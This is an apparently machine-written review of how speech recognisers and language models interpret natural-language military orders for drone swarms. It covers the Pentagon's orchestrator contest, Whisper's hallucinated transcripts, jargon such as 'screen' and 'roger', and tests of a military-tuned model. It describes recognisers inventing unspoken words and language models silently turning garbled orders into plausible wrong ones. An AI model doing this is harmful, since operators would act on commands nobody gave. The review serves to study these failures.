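# Ambiguous orders and grounding errors when language models interpret military instructions

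## How a spoken or typed order becomes a machine's action

Most military drones each need at least one trained person to operate them by remote control. Armed forces are now testing software that would let one person direct a group of uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles by speaking or typing an order in ordinary language. In many of these designs, a language model converts the order into commands for the machines. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, code or commands one small unit (a token) at a time.

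Ordinary language is quick and familiar to troops, but it is imprecise because speakers leave out whatever they expect the listener to work out. A soldier fills the gaps from training, a shared map and some knowledge of the commander's aim. Software has to fill them from its training data and sensors, or stop and ask. When an order has more than one reasonable reading, the software may act on the wrong one. Even when the wording is clear, the software may connect a phrase to the wrong bridge, truck or hour.

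### From words to movement

An invented order, the sample order from here on, shows how much work the software has to do:

> "Raven, send two drones to screen the bridge north of Santa Rosa and follow the white truck. Do not cross the river before 0600 unless the convoy has left."

If the order is spoken, the first stage is transcription, in which software converts the speech into text. The software has to transcribe "zero six hundred" as a time and "Santa Rosa" as a name, and missing a "not" would reverse the meaning of the second sentence. Noise makes this harder. A typed order skips this stage but can contain typing errors.

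Next, the program interprets the text by working out which actions it calls for, who is to carry them out and under what limits. The result is usually a structured record. For the sample order, it might hold one task of the type "screen" with two drones assigned, another of the type "follow", and a time-limited rule against crossing the river, with one exception. The record still consists of words, and nothing yet connects the entry "white truck" to a vehicle on a road.

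Grounding means linking words to the particular object, place, time or action they stand for, which is called their referent. The referent of "Santa Rosa" is a town with coordinates on a map. The referent of "the white truck" is a vehicle, which the software has only as a patch of pixels in a drone's video. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can match the phrase to the patch. Software can look up the town before launch, but it cannot ground "the white truck" until the truck appears on camera.

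In the planning stage, the software divides the work among the vehicles, draws routes and sets a sequence of events that stays within the limits. The last stage turns the plan into commands that each vehicle's own control system accepts, such as waypoints, altitudes and camera angles. Mistakes at this stage look more like ordinary programming faults, such as using feet instead of metres or sending a correct command to the wrong drone.

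Scout AI (2026), a Californian defence company, describes how the stages fit together in its product Fury, which it showed directing a ground vehicle and several drones. The commander enters an objective, and Fury builds a plan and waits for approval. It then gives each vehicle its task in natural language and generates instructions to suit that vehicle's interface in JSON, a text format of named fields and values. The account is marketing, but two details in it matter for misreadings. Natural language passes from the commander to the software and again from the software to the vehicles, so a phrase can change its meaning at either step. In the demonstration, a drone also identified the target vehicle only after the commander had approved the plan, so the commander could reject a plan for the wrong town at that stage but could not check whether the drone would pick the right truck.

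Real systems do not always separate the stages. One model may interpret and plan in a single pass, and a new sighting can make the software return to planning mid-mission. The division is still useful because it helps an investigator locate the error when, for example, a drone flies to the wrong bridge.

### What the sample order does not settle

An order is ambiguous if it has two or more reasonable readings that lead to different actions. It is underspecified if it omits information needed to choose one action. The sample order sounds like something a competent officer might say over a radio, and it has both faults several times over:

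- Is Raven an operator, the software itself or a group of drones? Does the second sentence bind everything under Raven's control, or only the two drones?
- Does "screen" carry a military meaning or an everyday one? From what distance should the drones do it, and until when?
- Which Santa Rosa, and which bridge, if more than one lies to the north?
- Do the two drones at the bridge also follow the truck, or does Raven follow it with something else? If the same drones do both, who watches the bridge once the truck drives away?
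- Which white truck, if the camera shows two of them, or none?
- Does flying over the river count as crossing it?
- Is 0600 local time or Coordinated Universal Time?
- Which convoy, leaving from where, and how would the drones learn that it had gone?
- If the truck crosses the river at 0540 with the convoy still in place, which instruction gives way?

Who follows the truck is ambiguous, since the grammar allows both answers. The order gives no indication of the screening distance, so that detail is underspecified. A sensible default can often fill such a gap, and a unit could agree on a standard distance in advance. Defaults work poorly for ambiguity, because only one of the two readings is intended, and software that always chooses the same reading may choose the wrong one.

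Ambiguity also depends on the scene. "The white truck" is a clear description when only one white truck is in view, but it could refer to either truck once a second one arrives. Checking the text of an order before launch will therefore miss some ambiguities.

A misreading is different from a correct reading of a wrong order. Suppose a commander orders drones to the northern bridge because he expects the enemy there, but the enemy uses the southern one. The software read the order correctly, so a better language model would not have helped. A slip of the tongue is harder to classify. If the commander says "north" but means "south", the software can interpret the words correctly and still send the drones to the wrong place. A listener who knew the mission's purpose might have noticed the mistake, as might the commander on hearing the order repeated. Anyone counting errors therefore needs a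 record of the commander's words, the software's reading and the commander's purpose. The outcome alone is not enough, because a drone can reach the correct truck despite a faulty reading, for instance when only one truck is on the road.

### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The idea of talking to military robots predates current language models. *Team Players*, Strachan's survey of such interfaces for a maritime magazine, describes the US Army's Joint Understanding and Dialogue Interface, which used statistical classifiers to infer what a soldier wanted from speech. University groups built Word2Wave and OceanChat, which turn human instructions into mission plans for underwater vehicles. Early swarm trials required little interpretation. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* reports that one Navy event put about a dozen boats through very simple manoeuvres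 and another used choreographed ones.

On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for dealing with commercial technology firms, opened a prize competition with the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works on drones in large numbers. The launch release (DIU, 2026) asked for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator", software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into actions by many types of vehicle. DIU offered up to $100 million and expected to make several awards. The work runs in sprints of increasing difficulty, and a company that fails to complete one drops out.

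The plain-language requirement came from Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then head of the Autonomous Warfare Group. He wanted commanders to use language that "expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", with no menus or programming. The Pentagon's examples of such orders range widely. "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east" (a USV is an uncrewed boat) is already close to a machine command. Another example, which Strachan quotes, tells the vehicles to shadow "that vessel" at twenty kilometres and avoid radar exposure, so the software has to work out which vessel is meant. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) quotes a third from the guidance to companies, in which vehicles should hold position, save battery and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". Somebody or something has to judge what counts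 as a threat, and the order includes no instruction for what the vehicles should do once one has crossed.

Under the same guidance, Breaking Defense reports, the orchestrator must work with intermittent communications and may eventually have to run with no connection to remote servers. This limits how far it can rely on asking operators questions, such as which truck to follow, because jamming could block the answer. The orchestrator must also give operators a realistic picture of whether they can reach the vehicles, so that they do not assume they still have control when they have lost it.

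People disagree about how much of this work a general-purpose language model should do, as OpenAI's role in the Pentagon's drone swarm competition illustrates. *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition*, a Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times, cites unnamed people who said OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' voice commands into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or hold targeting authority. An OpenAI spokesperson called the company's involvement cursory and said that two partners had chosen to include its open-source model in their bids. One of those bids, from the contractor Applied Intuition with Sierra Nevada Corporation and Noda AI, contained a diagram that placed OpenAI's software between the human operator and the machine, in a box titled "Orchestrator". SpaceX and xAI, by contrast, were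 reportedly working on the whole project, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*.

Some defence officials told Bloomberg that generative AI should be used only for translation, not to control drone behaviour. This limit prevents the model from picking a target on its own initiative, but it does much less to prevent misreading. Translating "follow the white truck" into a digital instruction requires deciding who should follow and sometimes which truck is meant. If the translation is wrong, the machine can carry out the wrong order even when every later component works perfectly.

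The contest was to last six months. On 19 November 2026, ten months after the launch, the department announced that the programme had advanced and that it would publish the results on completion, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Army Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) explains that both sponsoring offices had by then come under a new Pentagon office for unmanned systems. ExecutiveGov reported that evaluators had tested entries live and had weighed whether each one reduced the operator's workload and could integrate different vehicles. Neither criterion measures how often the software misreads an order, and the workload criterion can favour software that guesses what an unclear order means instead of asking the operator.

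### A Russian system

Developers in Russia presented a comparable product at a drone congress in St Petersburg in October 2026. Public information about it comes from the developers, mostly through the state news agency TASS. *В России создано ПО для голосового управления группой БПЛА*, a report in the Russian technology outlet CNews, attributes the software to an unnamed company resident at the Ushkuynik research and production centre, while Вести.ru's *В России создали систему управления роем дронов с помощью голоса* (2026) credits the centre itself.

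According to the developers, the operator speaks or types a task into an application, which recognises and checks the command. The system then analyses whether the ground or air vehicles can do the job, divides the mission among them and waits for the operator to confirm by hand. The operator can follow progress, end the task or assign new targets. The reports give no accuracy figures and do not name the recognition technology, which may or may not be a language model. Life.ru's *Сказал — передал команду* (2026) notes that the developers gave no introduction date or number of vehicles.

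The feasibility check and the manual confirmation catch different errors. The feasibility check tests whether the drones can perform a task, so it will stop an order that exceeds their range but will allow a trip to the wrong bridge if that bridge is close enough. Only the person confirming the order can catch that error, and only if the screen shows the chosen bridge on a map. A screen that just repeated the operator's words would look correct whichever bridge the software had picked.

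### How errors accumulate

Suppose that each of the five stages handles 98% of orders correctly and that failures at different stages are independent. The chance that all five stages handle an order correctly is then 0.98⁵, or about 90%. If each stage is right 95% of the time, that chance falls to 77%. For all five stages to handle 99% of orders correctly, each would have to be right about 99.8% of the time. In a mission with twenty orders, each with a 90% chance of being handled correctly, the chance of no errors is about 12%. These figures are illustrative and don't describe an actual system.

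In practice, the stages are not independent. An order shouted in a hurry over engine noise is likely to be both hard to hear and badly phrased, so failures at different stages tend to fall on the same orders. This overlap reduces the number of orders that contain any error. If five stages are each right 98% of the time, two orders in every hundred go wrong when the failures overlap completely, and ten go wrong when they don't overlap at all. The overall accuracy is therefore between 90% and 98%, and assuming independence puts it near the bottom of that range.

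That holds only if each stage keeps its 98% on the material it receives in use. A test of interpretation alone would normally start from a correct transcript, but in the field the component gets transcripts with mistakes, and its rate may drop. Language models can make these mistakes harder to see. They tend to fill in gaps and make assumptions, as Strachan warns, so the interpretation stage can turn a garbled sentence into a complete task with no trace of the garbling.

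Dependence between stages can also help. If the transcript reads "Santa Rose" and the map of the area shows only Santa Rosa, a later stage can restore the name, and the order succeeds although transcription failed. A person who reviews the plan may also correct errors. The error rate of the whole system therefore can't be calculated from the error rates of its parts, and has to be measured by giving the system real orders and observing how the vehicles move.

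### Where the figures come from

Little public evidence on error rates comes from military systems. As of November 2026, the Pentagon had not released its competition results. Scout AI's release describes a successful demonstration but gives no count of failed attempts, and the Russian developers' statements describe only their systems' functions. Strachan's survey shows that military and university laboratories have worked on the problem for years, but it reports no error rates for the systems it names.

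In place of direct military evidence, this section has to rely on robotics research and on tests in which a language model reads a written order and returns a written answer. A household robot that hears "bring me the cup next to the sink" goes through much the same stages as a drone group under the sample order. The experimenter knows which cup is the right one and can repeat the trial hundreds of times to measure how often the robot fails and at which stage. Text-only tests measure how the model interprets the order, but not whether a camera would have found the truck.

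The substitution biases the figures, but it is hard to say in which direction. Kitchens have no jamming, no brevity codes and nobody trying to deceive the robot, so household results may overstate how well a military system would perform. But trained operators with a fixed vocabulary and a confirmation step might do better than volunteers who talk to a robot however they like. Household and text-only studies are better evidence of which kinds of order cause trouble than of how often a fielded drone system would misread one.

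## Misheard and invented words in spoken orders

Breaking Defense judged that voice control was probably the biggest challenge in the Pentagon's orchestrator contest. Troops still have good reasons to want it, since most people talk faster than they type and a soldier in combat would rather have their hands free for a weapon. The company Primordial says it has field-tested voice-operated drones for US Army special operators, but gives no error rates. Published error rates come mostly from air traffic control, laboratory drone tests and general speech research.

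### How a recogniser writes text

A speech recogniser cuts a recording into short slices and measures how much energy each slice has at each pitch. In most current designs, a neural network called the encoder turns those measurements into a numerical summary of the sound. Another network, the decoder, then writes the transcript one token at a time, basing each token on the encoder's summary and the words already written.

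The decoder is a kind of language model because it uses its own earlier words. This helps when the sound is unclear, since "Rosa" is more likely than "roads" after "Santa". *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) explains how it also causes errors in Whisper, OpenAI's freely available recogniser, which most of the relevant tests use. When the sound carries little or no evidence of speech, the decoder falls back on the patterns of its training text and produces a fluent but invented sentence, which researchers call a hallucination. Whisper cannot output a token for silence, so the only right response to an empty recording is to stop without writing anything, and it does this badly.

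### What word error rate measures

The standard score for a transcript is the word error rate, which compares it with a correct transcript made by a person:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

A substitution is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion is a missing word, and an insertion is a word that nobody said. The sample order has 31 words when read aloud, with "0600" as "zero six hundred". A recogniser that drops "not" makes one deletion, an error rate of 1/31 or about 3%, but turns the order into an instruction for the drones to cross the river before 0600. A recogniser that drops "the" all four times has a higher error rate, 13%, but is less dangerous because the order keeps its meaning.

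The score also depends on spelling conventions. If the correct transcript has "zero six hundred" and the recogniser writes "0600", a strict comparison counts three errors even though the time is correct. Invented text can push the rate above 100%, because insertions have no upper limit, and if nobody spoke, the formula divides by zero. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) explains that studies of invented text therefore count how often a recogniser writes anything when the correct transcript is empty.

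### Radio, noise and accents

Air traffic control is the closest well-studied civilian case. Controllers give short orders, full of call signs and numbers, over a noisy radio. In *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications*, Wee, Wong and colleagues (2025) report one of the most useful tests, from work for the Republic of Singapore Air Force. They wanted a recogniser for Southeast Asian accents, so they further trained versions of Whisper on recordings from an internal repository. They compared their models with others on those recordings and on two public collections. ATCO2 holds real radio traffic from international airports, and ATCOSIM holds simulated control sessions by speakers with German, Swiss and French accents.

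| Model | ATCO2 | ATCOSIM | Southeast Asian recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small, untuned | 96.4% | 91.1% | 122.6% |
| Whisper large-v3, untuned | 79.0% | 80.4% | 93.4% |
| Whisper large-v3, tuned on ATCO2 | 37.6% | 46.3% | 55.3% |
| Whisper small, tuned on Southeast Asian recordings | 57.4% | 51.1% | 9.8% |

Tuning on 37 hours of local recordings made a small model far better than an untuned model several times its size. But the improvement carried over poorly to the two public collections, where the same small model got more than half the words wrong by this measure. In a coalition, a recogniser that works for one country's operators may therefore fail for another's. Even the best error rate, 9.8%, would mean about three wrong words in an order as long as the sample.

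The very high error rates for the untuned models should be read with some caution. *ASTRA* (2026), which describes a training simulator for controllers, cites an error rate of 24.03% for untuned Whisper on ATCO2, less than a third of what Wee and colleagues found for large-v3. It also cites 1.19% on ATCOSIM for a model tuned to that kind of material. Different clips, model versions or treatment of numbers could each produce the gap between the two untuned results, so comparisons within one test are more reliable than comparisons between tests.

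More recent results for a tuned recogniser fall between these extremes. In *ATCCaps* (2026), a Whisper model tuned for air traffic control had an error rate of 14.85% on one set of recordings and 20.02% on another. The remaining errors often involved long call signs, place names and dense technical phrasing. These words matter most in an order, and they are also the hardest to recover from context. Grammar is enough to restore a missing "the", but any digit is plausible inside a call sign and any hour is plausible after "before".

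Evidence from outside the recording can help identify call signs. *Utilizing Multimodal Data for Edge Case Robust Call-sign Recognition and Understanding* (2024) proposed a model that uses the command and the positions of nearby aircraft to work out which one a controller was addressing, and the model could sometimes compensate for a completely wrong transcript. A drone system could similarly check an order against its list of vehicles in the air, but this would help little if several of them could carry out the same order.

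Infantry radio may be harder to transcribe than air traffic control radio. *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication* (2024) found much higher error rates on police radio than are usual in air traffic control, and suggested that poorer audio was the reason. It also collected earlier figures for Whisper large-v2, an older version, that show the effects of noise and accent separately. The error rate was 2.7% on clean read speech, 19.7% on clean but accented speech and 25.5% on a collection of noisy speech.

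Cleaning up the sound before recognition often fails to help. Dargis, Znotins and colleagues (2026) collected authentic recordings of Latvian operational radio, with narrow bandwidth, background noise and broken-off sentences, and tried several methods of cleaning them. Some methods made the recordings sound better to people but made recognition worse. The main source of error was the mismatch between radio traffic and the speech used to train the models, while noise alone mattered less. Together with the Singaporean results, this suggests that an armed force would gain more from recording and transcribing its own radio traffic than from buying better filters.

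Loud enough noise makes an ordinary microphone useless for speech recognition. The review *Silent Speech Interfaces in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recognition gets rapidly worse once the noise is louder than the speech. Sensors attached to the skin pick up vibrations from the speaker's body instead and can still capture a signal in 125-decibel surroundings. None of these tests measured recognition during gunfire or with speakers who feared for their lives, so the error rate under those conditions is unknown.

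### Words that nobody spoke

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, measured how often Whisper invented passages when transcribing ordinary conversation. They took 13,140 clips, about ten seconds long on average, from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They ran the clips through Whisper in April and May 2023 and looked for transcripts that changed between runs and were longer than what the speaker had said. They then checked these by hand and confirmed invented passages in 187 clips, or 1.4%. The true rate was probably higher, because the method missed any invention that came out the same way twice. In one clip, the speaker mentioned bread and peanut butter, and Whisper added cooking instructions. About 38% of the transcripts with invented passages included something harmful, such as violence or a made-up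 name.

Whisper was more likely to invent text when a clip contained long pauses. Clips with invented text had an average of 5.3 seconds without speech, compared with 3.5 seconds in the others. This matters for radio, where an operator may press the transmit button and then stop to think.

OpenAI's later updates helped, and only 12 of the 187 clips still produced invented text when the researchers repeated the test in December 2023. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies produced none on the same clips, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen those clips because Whisper failed on them, which gave the other services an advantage. Newer evidence suggests that other recognisers also invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested several more recent recognisers on recordings of noise, for which the correct transcript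 was empty. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of the files, and Funasr-ASR did so for 29.3%. The paper's own system did so for 4.5%, though on a set of recordings that its developers had put together.

Invented words become much more common when a recording contains no speech. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) reports that Whisper large-v3 produced words for 40.3% of more than 300,000 such clips, which included animal sounds, machines, white noise and silence. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35% of the invented text, which reflects the video transcripts in Whisper's training data. Clip length mattered more than the kind of sound. In a smaller test, Whisper invented text for 52% of one-second clips, 12% of ten-second clips and 62% of thirty-second clips.

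Zolkepli reports higher rates for the same model, Whisper large-v3, which produced words for 61.9% of 42 recordings of an empty room and for 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds without speech. These rates differ from those of Barański and colleagues partly because the recordings were different, and perhaps also because the settings were. Whisper's original software includes thresholds that discard doubtful text, but Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a program companies use to run such models in production, lacks them. A military contractor could choose Whisper based on published tests and then run it without the safeguards used in those tests.

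Most of these inventions would do little harm to a drone mission, because a phrase like "Thanks for watching" is not a task and a later stage can reject it. The risk may be greater once a recogniser has been tuned on military radio. If it invents the phrases most common in its training data, it might produce call signs and movement orders, which a later stage would accept. Wee and colleagues tested their models only on speech, so their results do not show whether this happens.

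Engineers can reduce the problem without replacing the recogniser by adding a voice activity detector, a small program that passes on only the parts of a recording it judges to contain speech. Barański and colleagues mixed short spoken sentences with other sounds and got a word error rate of 104.8% from Whisper alone, mainly because of invented and endlessly repeated text. A good detector reduced the rate to 8.0%, while a weaker one reduced it only to 68.3%. Dargis and colleagues found that voice detection gave the most consistent improvement on Latvian radio.

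Other methods change the recogniser itself. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) describes adjusting Whisper large-v3's internal signals as it runs. This cut the share of clips without speech for which Whisper invented text from 86.88% to 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of over 80% with no loss of accuracy.

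A recogniser that rarely invents words may also miss real ones. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose developers had trained it on sounds without speech. It wrote words for only 16.7% of the empty-room recordings, but it recovered just 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. It also wrote nothing for 58% of clips with a repeated word, so it could miss an operator shouting "stop, stop, stop".

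Zolkepli got a better result by training on both recordings without speech and recordings in which a voice actually says the phrases Whisper tends to invent. The best version invented words in 2.4% of the empty-room recordings and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. It still invented words in 47.8% of real-world recordings without a voice.

### How later stages repair or hide mistakes

The language model that reads the transcript can sometimes correct it, as in the "Santa Rose" example. Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*. They generated drone commands in synthetic voices with 11 accents, with and without added noise, and transcribed them with Whisper. A small language model then turned each transcript into a structured record of the action and the drone or team that should perform it.

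Whisper often wrote "too" for "two" and "read" for "red". It also turned "drone" into "drown" or "drum" and "show feed" into "Sophie". Without special instructions, the language model got both the action and the drone right for 50.56% of clean commands and 42.47% of noisy ones. When the researchers told it which sounds Whisper tends to confuse and which words made sense in a drone command, these figures rose to 70.48% and 62.85%. Wrongly executed critical commands, such as an unintended landing, fell from 32.0% to 7.4% in clean audio and from 41.4% to 15.3% in noisy audio.

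These numbers come from a deliberately harsh laboratory test. The researchers left the drone's name out of some commands and turned some harmless commands into critical ones, and a few of the synthetic recordings were hard for people to understand. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (2026) reports that researchers have tested drone systems that combine speech recognition and language models largely in controlled or simulated settings. The test still shows that knowledge of the possible commands corrected many mistakes, and that the system remained worse at identifying the drone than the action.

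A language model can repair a transcription error when the result looks odd. "Drone tree" cannot be right if the drones have numbers, so the model can safely change it to "drone three". But if Whisper writes "drone three" when the operator said "drone two", the transcript looks normal and the model has no reason to correct it. A wrong hour can go unnoticed in the same way, as can a missing "not" if the sentence is still grammatical. Repair can also create errors. Changing "Sophie" to "show feed" is correct in a test with no Sophie, but might be wrong in a unit that has one.

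The greater danger is still that the system turns a garbled order into a plausible but wrong one. An operator would question "follow the wide duck" on a screen, but not "follow the white truck". Ameri and colleagues partly guard against this by lowering the confidence score of every command that needed repair, which makes the system more likely to ask for confirmation. A design that passes on only the corrected sentence does not show that the order was repaired.

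In a command of two or three words, one transcription error can be enough to cause a misinterpretation. For *End-to-End Voice Intent Recognition for Spontaneous Human-Drone Interaction with Naive Users*, Henry, Rossato and colleagues (2026) recorded pairs of French students, one of whom gave spoken directions while the other flew a small drone. The speech was hurried and full of corrections such as "go left, no right". On 250 clear commands, a text classifier chose the correct direction 96% of the time from human transcripts and 79% of the time from Whisper's, although Whisper's word error rate on this speech was only 6.64%. Henry and colleagues attribute the difference more to the two-stage design than to transcription errors, but the same classifier did well on human transcripts, so the loss must have something to do with the text it received.

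A speech recogniser can preserve uncertainty by passing on several candidate transcripts with a score for each, although most systems discard all but the best. If "do not cross" and "do now cross" had similar scores, a later stage could detect that the constraint was uncertain and ask the operator. Ameri and colleagues passed on a single transcript, and the drone studies did not directly test passing on several.

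One case from the French study shows why keeping a list of candidates might help. A speaker said "à gauche" (to the left) with a vowel close to the one in "haut" (up), and the system chose "up" with a confidence of 0.48. "Left" came second at 0.27. A system that kept both answers could ask which one the speaker meant instead of acting on the first and climbing. Confidence was a useful signal across the whole test, with a median of 0.81 for correct answers and 0.46 for wrong ones. But the right words may not be on the list, and Barański and colleagues found that Whisper invented more text when they set it to explore more candidates.

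Another option is to interpret the audio directly, without a transcript. The system that confused "gauche" with "haut" did this, choosing among six directions and "no command". It was right on 93% of the clear commands, compared with 79% for the version that used Whisper, and it took 7 milliseconds instead of 202. Its accuracy depended heavily on French-specific training, since a similar model without it reached only 68%. Choosing among seven answers is also much easier than interpreting the sample order, which includes a place name, a time and an exception.

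Larger language models can take audio directly and handle open-ended sentences, but they can still invent words. In the *Whisper-Aware LLM* test, a tuned version of one such model, Qwen2-Audio, wrote text for 35.5% of the noise recordings, the highest rate of any system tested. Direct audio input also leaves the operator without a transcript to check. If the model misses the word "not", the operator has to find the mistake in the plan or in a read-back, in which the system repeats the order as it understood it.

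## Military terms, brevity codes and coalition languages

A language model can misinterpret a perfectly transcribed order because armed forces give ordinary words special meanings. The sample order tells two drones to "screen" a bridge. In everyday English, to screen something can mean to hide or shield it. In US Army usage, a screen is a security task in which a force watches for the enemy and gives early warning to the unit it protects. A model that interpreted "screen" as "hide" might have the drones lay smoke around the bridge instead of standing off and watching the approaches.

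### Screen, repeat and destroy

The US Army's *FM 3-90 Tactics* treats screen, guard and cover as separate security operations, all of which protect a larger force. A screening force mainly watches and reports, a guard force fights to gain time, and a covering force also fights but operates far enough from the larger force to act on its own. An armed drone that treated an order to screen as an order to guard could open fire when the commander mainly wanted a warning.

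The sample order is still ambiguous when "screen" is read in its military sense. A force normally screens other troops, but the order names only a bridge. The drones could watch the bridge itself or watch the roads beyond it on behalf of a nearby unit, and each reading would send them to a different place. Soldiers also use "screen" for hiding movement with smoke and for checking people at a checkpoint, so an instruction to "use the military meaning" would leave the software with several to choose from.

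A language model infers the meaning of "screen" from the surrounding words and the patterns of its training text, where a screen is usually part of a phone or a television. In the sample order, "drones", "river" and "convoy" all help the model infer the military meaning. A short command such as "screen left" gives it much less context, and the same phrase is also a direction in film-making.

"Repeat" is more dangerous because both of its meanings are plausible on a military radio. Indiana Military's *Radio-Telephone Procedures* reproduces older instructions that ban the word except in the text of a message. An operator who misses a transmission must ask the sender to "say again", because in the Royal Artillery "repeat" is an order to fire the last salvo again. Software limited to the everyday meaning would replay a message when a gunner wanted more fire, but if it used only the artillery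 meaning, it could attack a second time when an operator had simply missed the drone's report. Context may not show which meaning is intended, since both requests are likely just after a strike.

The words for attacking a target differ in how much damage they call for and how long the effect should last. The US Army's *FM 3-90-1* (2013) lists suppress, neutralise and destroy as separate tasks. To suppress an enemy gun is to stop it from doing its job for a time. To neutralise it is to make it unable to interfere with a particular operation, and to destroy it is to put it out of action until the enemy rebuilds or replaces it. In news reports, however, "neutralise" is often a polite word for "kill". A model that picked up this meaning could plan a lethal strike on a radar crew when jamming the radar would have been enough. A model could also make the opposite mistake and have a drone only suppress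 a gun it was ordered to destroy, and troops might then advance on the gun believing it had been destroyed.

A commander who orders an "attack by fire" must also specify whether the fire should destroy, fix, neutralise or suppress the enemy, according to Knowt's *Tactical Tasks and Operations*, a set of unofficial student notes. A trained subordinate would notice if the effect was missing, but a general-purpose language model might accept "attack the position by fire" as a complete instruction and choose an effect itself.

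### Brevity codes and changing glossaries

A brevity code is a word with a fixed military meaning, used to shorten radio messages. A pilot who calls "Winchester" has run out of ammunition, and one who calls "bingo" has only enough fuel left to get home safely. "Tally" means the speaker can see the target, while "visual" means the speaker can see a friendly aircraft or position.

In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army, Freestone compares brevity codes, call signs and standard order formats to programming languages. They make messages more explicit and less ambiguous, but they work only between people who have learned the same conventions. To anyone else, many codes look like ordinary English. For example, "Visual on the white truck" sounds like a report that a drone has found its target, but under the code it means that the truck is friendly.

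Radio procedure words cause similar trouble. In the instructions that Indiana Military reproduces, "roger" means only that the speaker has received the last transmission, while "wilco" means that the speaker will also comply. Films and everyday speech use "roger" to mean "yes", and a model's training text contains plenty of both. If a drone reports that it is ready to cross the river and the operator answers "roger", the operator has only acknowledged the report, but software could take the answer as permission to cross.

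An official glossary can settle many of these questions if the software uses the right one. The US Army's *FM 1-02.1* tells commanders and staffs to use it as a dictionary when they give instructions to subordinate units. Some of its definitions belong to the Army alone, some to all the US services and some to NATO. The *Glossary* for the Army's tactics manual adds the label "(Army)" to terms whose Army and joint definitions differ. A word can therefore have two correct meanings within one country's forces, so the software must identify the speaker's service and whose rules govern the operation.

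Meanings also change from one edition to the next, sometimes quickly. The US Army's *Operational Terms and Military Symbols* is dated 31 August 2012, and its second change, issued on 28 November of that year, replaced the whole chapter of definitions. The contents page of an older Army manual, *FM 1-02*, marks the section on brevity codes as rescinded.

Old editions of the Army's glossary stay online after they are replaced, and a model may have trained on several without learning which one is in force. A widely copied old definition could influence the model more than the current one. Developers can reduce this risk by giving the model the current glossary with each order, but someone then has to keep the glossary up to date on every machine. If an operator and a drone use different editions, the drone can apply a different definition from the one the operator meant, even though both definitions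 come from official doctrine.

### What tests of military knowledge measure

A general model can learn military vocabulary if developers train it further on military documents. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) did this for the company EdgeRunner AI by training gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI had released for public use, on 1.6 million records. They made the records by using other language models to turn military documents and websites into questions and answers. The finished model can run on a laptop without a network, which would help a unit if an enemy jammed its communications.

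The company compared its model with GPT-5, then one of the strongest general models, on four sets of questions. Three US Army officers vetted three of the sets, and a former Army cyber specialist wrote the fourth from scratch. The models answered in their own words, and another language model graded the answers. The company published relative error rates but not the scores themselves. With both models set to a medium amount of reasoning, the results were:

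| Subject | Questions | EdgeRunner's errors compared with GPT-5's | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms, mainly infantry | 180 | 27% fewer | 0.102 |
| Combat medicine | 446 | 32% more | 0.082 |
| Cyber operations | 142 | 39% more | 0.420 |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | 5% fewer | 0.003 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. Only the smallest difference in the table is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, because it is based on by far the most questions. Across three reasoning settings and four subjects, EdgeRunner's model did significantly better in three comparisons and significantly worse in two, with no significant difference in the other seven.

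FitzGerald and colleagues describe these results as parity with GPT-5, apart from the two losses, which is too strong a claim for the smaller sets. A test with 142 questions can easily miss a real difference, so the cyber result doesn't show which model is better. The general set is firmer evidence that a small, specialised model can compete with a much larger one on military facts, although EdgeRunner's model did worse than GPT-5 on that set at the lowest reasoning setting.

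The test conditions may also have favoured the specialised model. The company made three of the four question sets with a version of the process that produced the model's training data, although it searched for and removed overlapping questions. It also gave the models no standing instructions. A developer using GPT-5 in a real system would probably tell it which country's doctrine to follow, which might improve its answers.

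Training a model on military text does not guarantee improvement. Two of the company's trial runs differed only in the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. The run with the rate ten times higher made more than four times as many errors on the combat arms questions and about twice as many on the general set. A buyer therefore needs test results for the exact version on sale, not just a description of its training data.

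These tests measure whether a model can answer questions about doctrine, not whether it can carry out an order. A model might define "screen" correctly and still send the drones too close to the bridge, or record the task as "guard" when it fills in a mission plan. Conversely, if engineers have linked the word "screen" to a suitable flight pattern, a drone can carry out the order correctly even if its language model cannot define the term.

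An experimenter could test a drone system's actions by giving it the same order three times, with "screen", "guard" and "cover" in turn, and checking whether the drones' positions and permission to fire changed correctly. Ameri and colleagues scored the action chosen in response to spoken drone commands, but the commands were simple ones such as landing or showing a camera feed.

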